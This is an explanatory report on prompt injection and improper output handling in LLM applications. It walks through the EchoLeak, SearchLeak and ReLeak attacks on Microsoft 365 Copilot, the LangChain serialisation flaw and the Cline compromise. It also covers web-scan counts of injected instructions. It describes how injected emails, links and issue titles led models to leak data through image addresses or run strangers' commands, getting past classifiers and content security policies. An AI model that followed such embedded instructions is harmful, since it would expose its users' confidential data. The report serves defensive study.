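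According to the guide, the default settings are for getting a trial version running quickly. That guidance does not help a developer who puts the trial version into service without reading it. In March 2026 a researcher using the name Goku (2026), in *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution*, reported the same weakness in older code still included in version 2.0.2. Organisations that use any version of Vanna should therefore check how they have set it up.

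Some tools run generated code by design. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* documentation states that the data-analysis library executes Python written by models, and recommends a sandbox for applications that outsiders can use. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes running the Python inside the user's browser instead of on the application's server, which keeps harmful code off the server. The browser already isolates web pages from the rest of the user's computer.

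A sandbox still has to contain the data the code is supposed to analyse. If it also has an open internet connection, the code can send that data out. If the code only has to draw a chart, the developer can usually cut the connection completely.

The same caution applies to a shell, the program through which people and software give commands to an operating system. A developer who wants the model to compress files, for instance, can write the command in advance and let the model choose only the file. Passing the model's own text to the shell would let the model run any command the application is allowed to run.

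### Requests, files and terminals

An agent that reads web pages usually has a tool for fetching them. The model writes an address, and a server inside the company makes the request. That server may have access to internal systems that are invisible from outside, such as an administration page that requires no password because only company machines can connect to it. An outsider who controls the address can reach those systems through the server. This attack is called server-side request forgery. *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM05*, from the security testing company StackHawk, lists it among the results of poor output handling, along with attacks through file paths.

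Developers keep a list of permitted destinations for requests. They have to check each request's final destination, because a permitted site can redirect it elsewhere. If the agent needs the whole public web, a list is impractical, but developers can instead put the fetching tool on a network that can't reach internal systems.

File paths cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. An application might save reports in one folder and let the model choose the file names. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above this one", so a name that contains them can put a report in another folder, such as the one that holds the application's settings. The software should work out the final location and reject anything outside the reports folder. It is simpler still to generate the file name in ordinary code and use the model's suggested name only as a label.

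Terminals are the text windows where programmers type commands and, increasingly, use coding assistants. A terminal displays most characters but treats some as instructions. ANSI escape sequences, for example, can change the text's colour, move the cursor or erase a line, which is useful for progress bars. In a model's output, they could hide part of a command from the programmer who has to approve it, so the software should strip them or print them as visible symbols.

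The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that users can also be harmed when they copy a model's output into a terminal, a script or an administration console. Fixes in the receiving software are unlikely to help, because the command is valid and comes from an authorised person. This is one of the few output-handling problems that a usage rule can address, by telling staff not to run commands they don't understand.

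OWASP has widened its definition as these uses have spread. Invicti, which sells security testing, reports in its summary *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the August 2026 entry adds terminals and code editors. The entry also adds programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output refers to, and treats them as a route for data exfiltration. It now covers more, but it fell to last place among the ten.

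Another addition is insecure code that AI assistants write for programmers. Respan describes it as the same failure at a different point, because a company is again using a model's output without checking it enough. The harm can take much longer to occur, since flawed code may sit in a product for years, whereas a web page runs a script as soon as it loads. OWASP had already warned in 2025 that assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and that developers may then download malicious ones. The established protection is to review the code and confirm that each suggested package is real and comes from a known source.

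### Structured data and tool arguments

When a model calls a tool, it writes its request as structured data, which is text with named fields. A request to pay a supplier could look like this:

`{"supplier": 4821, "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "EUR"}`

A schema describes what such a request may contain. Here it could require the supplier field to be a whole number, the amount to be between 0 and 5,000, and the currency to be the euro or the pound, and allow no other fields. The software checks each request against the schema and rejects any that do not fit. Asking the model to follow the format cannot replace this check, for the same reason that asking it for chart code did not protect Vanna.

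In one of OWASP's scenarios, this check is missing. A chatbot uses an extension to help produce its replies, and the extension also has administrative functions intended for a different, more privileged model. The chatbot passes its response straight to the extension, which shuts down for maintenance. The developer had assumed that only the privileged model would use those functions, but no software enforced this.

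Sometimes the structured data is internal to the software, and the developer may not know it is there. LangChain, a free library for building LLM applications, was one example. It often saves objects, such as the messages in a conversation, by turning them into text, a step called serialisation, and rebuilds them later. LangChain adds a reserved marker to the text so that it can recognise its own objects when it loads the text again.

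The saving functions did not escape the reserved marker when it appeared in ordinary data, much the same omission as the unescaped apostrophe in O'Brien. LangChain then treated that data as one of its own objects when loading it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a database entry that reproduces the maintainers' advisory, identifies the extra fields that accompany a model's response as the most common attack route. Prompt injection can influence those fields, and several ordinary LangChain features save and reload them.

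An attacker could create only objects of approved types this way, but some of those types could do damage. One type looked up a value in the server's environment variables, where many applications keep their passwords and access keys, and the old settings allowed this by default. Others could make network requests or work with files as soon as LangChain created them. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, concluded that even an attacker who never saw the model's replies could have extracted a secret. Its researcher suspected that an attacker might also be able to run arbitrary code, but did not find a direct way to do it.

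GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Cyata reported it on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers published a fix and an advisory by Christmas. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 escape the marker so that ordinary data is treated as data. They also load a narrower set of objects by default, look up secrets only if the developer asks for it, and block a type of template that can run code. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw with its own advisory.

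According to Cyata, the flaw had existed for two and a half years in a library that was downloaded about 98 million times in the month before the advisory. Many of those downloads were automatic, and the total does not show how many applications used the affected features. Still, an organisation that had not written any of the faulty code, or even heard of LangChain, could have had the flaw if a supplier's product included the library. Organisations need to know which software their AI products contain and to install the updates.

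### When the output is valid and still harmful

All of these fixes stop text from having effects that its form should not allow, but they don't check whether a permitted action is the right one.

Suppose the purchasing assistant prepares payment requests that include the bank account to pay. The supplier's latest invoice is genuine, but a criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox and added a hidden instruction to use a different account. The assistant writes a request with the correct supplier, the correct amount and the criminal's account number. The request passes schema validation because every field is present and of the right type. Any check digits in the account number, which exist to catch typing errors, are also correct because the account is real. The database stores the request through a parameterised query and the dashboard encodes it correctly for display, but the company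 still pays the criminal.

The software could catch this only by comparing the request with something the email could not have changed. The company probably has a record of each supplier's bank details, which someone confirmed when the supplier was approved. A payment system could reject any account that doesn't match this record. Better still, the developer could remove the account number from the request, as in the three-field example above. The model would name the supplier, and ordinary code would look up the account.

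This approach works for any value the company already holds in a reliable form, such as a colleague's email address or the price in a signed contract, but not for a value that has to come from the untrusted document. The company learns how much it owes this month from the invoice, so an attacker who can alter the invoice can raise the amount, up to any limit the schema sets. Comparing the amount with the original purchase order, if there was one, would reduce this risk.

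Reading data raises the same difficulty. In the supplier's original attack, the assistant searches for the prices the company pays the supplier's competitors. The query is valid, the account is read-only, and the employee is entitled to see the prices. A colleague preparing for a negotiation might run the same search. To block it, the software would have to take into account that this employee had asked only for a summary, or limit in advance what the assistant can look up while a stranger's document is in its context.

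The summary that omits the penalty clause is even harder to guard against. It is plain text, with no script, image or command, so it passes every check unchanged. Software can prevent the summary from doing anything except appear on the screen, but it can't guarantee a fair account of the document.

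## How could an unopened email take company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, even though Copilot already had checks on what went into its model and what came out. They called the attack EchoLeak. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Over the next eighteen months, researchers got data out of Copilot in several other ways, and Microsoft fixed those flaws too.

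### From a work question to a leak

Copilot can search whatever the employee has permission to read, and only employees can ask it questions. But Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the EchoLeak flaw, points out in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the connection to the mailbox exposes Copilot to people outside the organisation.

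An attack on the purchasing employee would have started with a plain-text email from an outsider. It has no attachment or malware, so it passes the spam filter and stays unread in the inbox. A few days later, the employee asks Copilot what the company agreed with a supplier about delivery times. Copilot retrieves the contract, some messages between colleagues, and the outsider's email, which looks relevant to the question. All of this enters the context as one sequence, and the model follows the email's instructions along with the employee's request. Its answer includes an image whose address contains confidential text from the context.

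As soon as the answer appears, the employee's browser requests the image through a Microsoft service, which passes the image's address, including the confidential text in it, to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

The attacker could not know what the employee would ask, and Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the question. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often. The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, such as the earlier conversation, the files it had just retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. Those files were limited to ones the employee had permission to read.

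The researchers developed the zero-click version in stages. In an early version, the answer contained a link that the employee had to click. In a later one, the data left through an image, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The final version required neither a click nor an accepted invitation. The injected email served much the same purpose in each version, and what the employee had to do depended on how the data left.

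### Four safeguards that failed

Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections before they reach the model. The classifier missed the email. Catching it would have stopped the attack, regardless of the weaknesses further on. Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of good collections of real injections for training and to how widely attacks can vary in topic, tone and language.

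Copilot's software also removed links to outside websites from an answer before the employee could click them, but it missed some. A link was the obvious way to get data out because Copilot could not send email on its own.

If an outside image got into an answer, the page's content security policy was supposed to stop the browser from loading it. The policy allowed images from about 30 addresses, most of them for Microsoft's own services, so the browser would have blocked a direct request to an attacker's website. But one of the permitted services would fetch content from other addresses on request.

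Finally, Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, so an employee might notice that an unfamiliar email had contributed to it. This was the only safeguard that relied on the employee, and in the demonstration the answer did not mention the email. Even a correct list of sources would have come too late to prevent the leak, because the browser is already requesting the image when the list appears with the answer. It might have helped someone report the leak afterwards.

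Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made some repairs in April and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. The flaw therefore stayed open for about four months after the report, without customers knowing. The public learned of it on 11 June. Security researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, because announcing it would also inform attackers.

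According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. A copy of Microsoft's advisory, in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists "No" under whether the flaw was exploited. Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to look for traces of an attack, but the advisory does not explain how it looked. Reddy and Gujral say more cautiously that there was no evidence of exploitation. They rely almost entirely on Aim's account for the technical steps, so their study does not independently reproduce the attack.

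### What is an LLM scope violation?

Ravia's team proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from untrusted content lead a model to use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because an email sender outside the company, with no right to its data, used the model to control what happened to a confidential document.

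Ravia argues for a narrower term than "prompt injection" by analogy with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. Naming one kind, the stack overflow, helped programmers develop a specific defence, a check value in memory that reveals the damage before an attacker can exploit it. Ravia hopes a narrower term could similarly lead to a defence that detects when an outsider's text causes the AI to draw on internal data, rather than one that tries to recognise malicious wording.

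Scope violations are hard to detect because Copilot's normal work also combines outsiders' emails with internal documents. For example, an employee might ask whether a supplier's new offer is cheaper than the current contract. In an attack, the outsider asks for the combination instead of the employee, but the model's output doesn't reliably show who asked. The definition describes the harm well but doesn't give developers a way to detect it. Aim said it had developed a product that protects against scope violations, but Ravia's article reports no tests of it.

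### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft address

Varonis' *SearchLeak* describes an attack on the search page of Copilot's business version. Varonis, which sells data security products, published the paper on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. This time the employee had to click a link, which the attacker could send by email or in a chat message.

The link went to a genuine Microsoft address and contained text for the search box. When the employee clicked, Copilot treated that text as the employee's own request and searched their mailbox, calendar and files. The "Summarize with AI" buttons worked the same way.

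Two ordinary web faults then let the data out. The first was that Copilot's software made the answer harmless only after the model had finished writing it. By then, the browser had already displayed part of the answer and requested an image in it. The second was that the image's address was at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the content security policy allowed and which would fetch an outside address on request. The attack needed both faults and the injected request, so blocking any one of the three would have stopped it.

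In its demonstration, Varonis extracted only the subject line of an email, but even that can do harm because some services put one-time login codes there. Varonis warned that an attacker could also have obtained the text of emails, meeting notes and any company files the employee could open, including salary and acquisition documents.

The employee could stop this attack by not clicking the link, but was unlikely to. Staff often learn to check whether a link leads to a website they trust, and this one did. For the same reason, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that phishing and web filters might have difficulty detecting it. Varonis advises staff to inspect Microsoft links that contain long encoded text, and to report Copilot if it starts searching their email unasked. Few employees could tell such a link from an ordinary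 long one, and once Copilot is searching, a report may help the security team but is unlikely to prevent the theft.

Varonis had used the same technique in an earlier attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web, Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026. Varonis was surprised to find that the technique also worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

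### Why did SearchLeak get two scores?

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses a formula to turn an analyst's ratings of a flaw on eight measures into a score from 0 to 10.

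They agreed on seven of the eight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026), from the US standards agency that runs the database, shows that Microsoft rated the attack as requiring user interaction and NIST did not. For a flaw like this one, the formula adds a figure for the damage to a figure for how easy the attack is, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

| | Damage | Ease of attack | Score |
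|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: user interaction required | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| NIST: no user interaction | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

Microsoft's rating fits the published attack better, because the victim has to click. NIST's stated reason for its rating was "User Interaction not identified". It may have relied on the description in Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). That description is one sentence about an attacker disclosing information over a network, with no mention of a click, although the advisory's scoring data records one. Microsoft also labelled the flaw "Critical", its highest severity rating, even though Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) places a CVSS score of 6.5 in the medium range.

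The database's scores can mislead an organisation deciding where staff training might help. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the database's ratings for EchoLeak, which match its ratings for SearchLeak on all eight measures. Both flaws therefore score 7.5 in the database, although an alert employee might have refused to click SearchLeak's link and had no similar chance to stop EchoLeak.

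### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks acquired Aim in September 2025, and Ravia's team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each began much as EchoLeak had. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a malicious email stayed unread in the inbox until the employee made a legitimate request, and Copilot then retrieved the email and followed its instructions. The victim did not open, click on or approve anything.

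The attacks differed in how the data got out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives these details:

| Way out | How the data left | Identifier | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loaded an image, and Bing passed the data in its address to the attacker's server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Saved file | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
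| Code | Copilot ran code that sent the data to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The saved-file attack was possible because Copilot could write Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which Microsoft's systems processed later. The browser's content security policy therefore did not apply, and even an employee who read Copilot's answer closely would not have seen the request.

The code attack was the most direct, and Microsoft scored it at 8.6. Copilot runs Python code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection, but the block failed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented the block, so customers who read the documentation would have had good reason to think data could not leave this way.

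Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. It says it knows of no exploitation, but it cannot inspect every customer's Copilot and could have missed some. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they did not need to do anything. Two of the three identifiers still had no full public record when Faisal's article appeared on 5 December, so most of the public detail came from the finders, who sell AI security products.

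Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato benefits from that conclusion, but its results offer some support for it. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks, more than a year after the first one.

### What kept coming back

In each of these attacks, an outsider's text reached the model, the model had access to internal data, and something in or around Copilot could send data out. Microsoft fixed these flaws, and no published account reports that the original EchoLeak email worked again. But later attacks met the same three conditions in other ways. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes one in August 2026, a chain called CoSnitch that used malicious links and instructions planted in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed that on its servers as well.

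Fixing one way of sending data out through Bing can leave others open. SearchLeak used Bing to pass data to an attacker, and Microsoft announced on 4 June 2026 that it had fully mitigated that flaw. When Varonis published the details, it advised security teams to review every permitted site that fetches addresses on request. Within about two months, Cato reported another attack that sent data out through Bing.

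As Faisal points out, Copilot's new abilities to display images, write files and run code each became another way for data to leave. Microsoft can close these routes as it learns of them, but it can't easily remove the other two parts of the combination, because employees want Copilot to read mail from customers and suppliers and to answer from the company's own files.

These attacks show that fixing one flaw gives little assurance that the next ordinary email won't start a leak. They aren't evidence that Copilot is less secure than competing assistants. It is widely used and holds valuable data, so researchers have good reason to keep testing it.

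### What could a customer have changed?

Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation" of EchoLeak. Aim had a commercial interest in this claim, because the same article recommends Aim's product, which companies might buy if their existing settings cannot protect them.

Staff usage rules would have done little to stop this attack. The employee used an approved tool for an ordinary question, and leaving the email unopened made no difference. Checking the answer would have been too late, because the browser sent the data while displaying it. Deleting the email might have kept it out of a later search, but the employee had no reason to single it out from other unread mail.

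The claim about settings is too strong if taken literally, since an administrator could have withheld Copilot from staff who handle the most sensitive data. It is more plausible for the staff who kept Copilot. The email could come from any sender and contained only text, so ordinary mail security had little to detect. At a company firewall, the traffic would have appeared as a request to Teams, which the company probably needed. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. If so, customers probably had no equivalent setting before.

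But administrators could have limited the loss by restricting which files each employee could open. Copilot reads with the employee's permissions, so if the purchasing employee could open only the purchasing department's files, an attacker could not have used that employee's Copilot to reach salary records. This also applies to SearchLeak and ReLeak. Restricting access would not have protected the supplier prices, which the employee needs for work.

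Customers could do slightly more to protect themselves against SearchLeak. An employee could choose not to click the link, and a security team could search its records for suspicious Copilot links, as Varonis recommends. But the team would have had little reason to look until Varonis published the attack, and by then Microsoft had fixed it.

Microsoft runs the classifier, the link filter, the list of permitted sites and the sandbox, so customers could not change them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists EchoLeak as a flaw in an exclusively hosted service. Customers therefore did not have to install a fix, but they had to wait for Microsoft to make one. ReLeak's image route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it, and Cato published the attack eighteen days after the fix.

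## How often does this happen outside research?

Well-documented cases with victims are rare, although researchers have published many demonstrations and counted thousands of attempts, most of them trivial. Demonstrations against Copilot show that an attacker could use an unopened email to steal a company's data, but none of these attacks has a known victim. Injected text on live websites is evidence that people outside research are trying to steer AI systems, but it doesn't show that they succeed or cause harm.

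Research demonstrations get most of the attention. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, and the memory that agents keep between conversations. Yaniv Miron, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told IT Brief New Zealand that research and speculation, rather than attacks in the wild, have driven "the vast majority of reporting" on prompt injection. His remark carries some weight because Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks and would gain little by playing them down.

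### Injected text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the most detailed count of attempts. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their sample contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were something else, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

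This is about 8 pages per million. An AI system that read 10,000 random pages from the archive each day would come across an injection about once every twelve days.

The researchers also searched two services that catalogue internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They then sorted the injections by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one injection several purposes:

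| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce nonsense or fail | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

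Much of this looks like website owners resisting the programs that collect their pages for AI companies. The sites' own operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. The totals overstate how many people were involved, because 54 wordings accounted for 95% of cases, and one wording appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts.

Some injections were more like the attacks on companies. Forty-eight promoted a job candidate, like the hidden line in the CV that David C describes. Another 157 were written to make an AI system run commands, some of them destructive. Of the 13 aimed at data, nine targeted the developer's hidden instructions and only four secrets.

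Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, by having 13 models summarise pages in 5,200 trials. At worst, smaller models that received a page as plain text, without its formatting codes, followed the injected instructions 8% of the time. When the software kept the page's structure, models followed them between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time.

A search for known phrases will miss an attacker who avoids them. A thief who wants one company's data also has little reason to put the instructions on a public page, because an email would reach the company directly. The 13 cases are therefore good evidence that few people were using web pages to steal data from AI systems in late 2025, but they are almost no evidence of how many were using email.

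Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, promotion, attempts to influence AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections were designed to obtain data, and others to delete files on the user's machine. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google's staff did not find significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

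Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. The increase may include further experiments as well as serious attacks. The scan also left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login.

A March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarming. Drawing on the company's own monitoring data, Unit 42 said that attackers are now using indirect prompt injection. Its twelve examples include two websites designed to get AI agents to send $5,000 to an account the attackers controlled. Another page promoted a scam offer for "military glasses" and contained hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

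Unit 42 called the glasses page the first real-world case of its kind, but said it knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use. The most common purpose in its data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), while attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. Unit 42 did not publish the total from which it calculated these percentages. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells filters for such pages.

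Other security companies have reported smaller collections of injections. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten found on live sites, whose aims include fraud and the theft of access keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These examples suggest that some injections on the web are serious attempts to cause harm, but they don't establish that any agent followed the instructions.

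The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft counted are also attempts, made by ordinary companies looking for customers. So far, people seem to have taken up prompt injection more readily for publicity than for theft.

### Tools for sale

That may be changing. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The evidence comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which describes discussions and advertisements on closed criminal forums. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the products on offer include tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions.

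Most of these formats would reach a company by email, which a scan of the public web does not cover. A ready-made generator would also allow attacks by people who could not write an injection themselves.

An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects buyers, but it does not establish that the tool works or that anyone has used it against a company. Proofpoint wrote that organisations were likely to see some of the techniques in the coming months, which suggests it was not yet seeing them regularly in its customers' mail.

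### The Cline compromise

One of the clearest cases with actual victims involved Cline, an AI coding assistant whose users received software they had not asked for. Programmers can install Cline's command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. Anyone can report a problem with Cline by opening an "issue" on its GitHub project page.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated reader that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new GitHub issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could write an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine where it read them, so instructions in an issue's title could lead Claude to run a stranger's code. The reader had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared stored files with the automated process that published new versions, and an intruder could use those files to reach the publishing credentials.

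Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the automated reader within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token (a kind of password for programs) and left the exposed one working.

Early on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without agreeing to it. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a security blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline's extensions for two popular code editors were unaffected.

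Cline says that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. The harm was therefore modest, but only because of the software the intruder chose. OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on, and the intruder could have used the same token to deliver software designed to steal data.

Prompt injection probably played a role, but this is not certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown person "reportedly exploited" prompt injection to get the credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* blames a bug hunter who found Khan's demonstration before Khan announced it. Cline presents the flaw as the cause, but says only that an attacker could have stolen the token. Khan says he tested the flaw on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own.

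The programmers had updated a tool from its official source, as a usage rule would normally tell them to, and nothing they typed into Cline made any difference. Cline's developers made the decisions that mattered. They gave a program that reads strangers' text the power to run commands, left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks, and failed to confirm that the old token had stopped working.

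Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues and says any future automation of that task will be read-only and unable to run commands. It has also dropped long-lived npm tokens and now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

### OWASP's incident count

OWASP ranked the risks of LLM applications by practitioners' judgement alone until 2026, when it also used records of what had gone wrong. According to ReversingLabs, which sells software security products, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Using automated classifiers, it found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

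Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners still counted for three quarters of the ranking:

combined score = ¾ × vote + ¼ × incidents

In a hypothetical example, a risk that scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 0 for incidents gets a combined score of 7.5. It ranks above a risk that scores 7 for both, which gets a combined score of 7. OWASP chose the weights so that a single year of imperfect data could move a risk up or down without overturning the vote.

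Prompt injection stayed first under this system. Incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that someone or something acts on, rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top by incidents, although practitioners had put it near the bottom.

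Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth in the ranking, further than any other risk. Advait Patel, creator of the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that other risks had become more urgent and that output handling had not become safe. The drop doesn't show whether cases have become less common, because a risk can fall in the ranking while its cases increase.

The 7,714 "incidents" in OWASP's records probably also include many flaws that researchers found and companies fixed, alongside cases of real harm. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, for example, although Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

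### Does strong defence explain the low count?

OWASP concludes that the public count of prompt injection exploits understates the risk. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote in its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

This is plausible for blocked attacks, since no one enters an injected email in a public database when a filter blocks it. But a company that fixes a flaw often creates a record, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Hard work to find and fix flaws could therefore raise the count in vulnerability databases as easily as lower it.

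Companies also work hard to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP ranks second, yet for that risk the vote matches the incidents. Defence could explain the difference only if it worked much better against prompt injection than against disclosure. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which gives little reason to think it does.

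A simpler possibility is that few criminals have tried. The two web scans support this. One found only 13 attempts at data theft among more than 15,000 injections, and the other found little sophistication. Google suggests that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that until recently they considered prompt injection exotic and difficult. It adds that even an AI system that followed the injected instructions often could not carry out a harmful task reliably. Criminals may also have found ordinary phishing good enough.

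A quiet year gives a company some reason for confidence if defences similar to its own have been stopping attacks. But if attackers have mostly not tried, those defences have hardly been tested, and the criminal forums suggest that interest is growing. Google also expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI systems have become more capable and attackers can now automate more of their work.

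Some attacks may succeed without anyone noticing. If a summary leaves out a penalty clause, the company might blame the employee for missing it. In the Cline case, an outside monitoring service detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after it appeared, because anyone can inspect a public package. The answers an assistant gives inside a company don't get that outside scrutiny. Even at Cline, it was Khan who identified signs of compromise in the release process.

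Unnoticed attacks are a weak explanation on their own, because they could explain any lack of evidence. An attack is more likely to go unnoticed if it produces a slightly wrong answer than if it takes money from an account, since someone will eventually look for the money.

The evidence for mislabelling is more concrete. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) records the Cline case as "Malicious code in cline" and attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. A person or program sorting that entry would probably file it under supply chain attacks, which are a separate category on OWASP's list. The AI Incident Database attributes the same event to prompt injection. The title of Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak includes "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which would fit OWASP's second category better than its first.

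The categories overlap because some describe how an attack starts and others describe what it leads to. "Excessive agency", which rose from sixth to third, covers systems that can do too much damage when something manipulates their output. An agent that deletes files after reading a malicious email could fall under that category or prompt injection.

Mislabelling and low interest therefore have more public evidence behind them than strong defence does. All four explanations could still be partly true, and they lead to different expectations about data that companies hold but seldom publish:

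| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many attempts, nearly all blocked, with more successes against weakly defended products |
| Low attacker interest | Few attempts, even against weakly defended products |
| Unnoticed attacks | Old emails containing injections, followed by unexplained searches or outgoing data |
| Other labels | Injected text as the starting point of cases already on file as data leaks, stolen credentials or malicious code |

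Companies that run both the mailbox and the assistant, such as Microsoft and Google, are best placed to measure how often prompt injection happens. They could report how many injections they find per million emails, how many of those reach a model, and how many change what the model does. Counting only blocked emails would leave out the injections that the filter missed, so the companies would also need to search old mail with newer detectors and compare any injections they find with the assistant's records from the same time.

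Researchers outside these companies could set up decoys, such as a weakly protected assistant connected to a mailbox full of invented contracts and passwords. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use those passwords, so an attempt to log in with one would reveal a theft. If many decoys ran for months and nobody attacked them, low interest among attackers would look like the better explanation. Frequent thefts from decoys, combined with few from well-defended products, would support OWASP's view.

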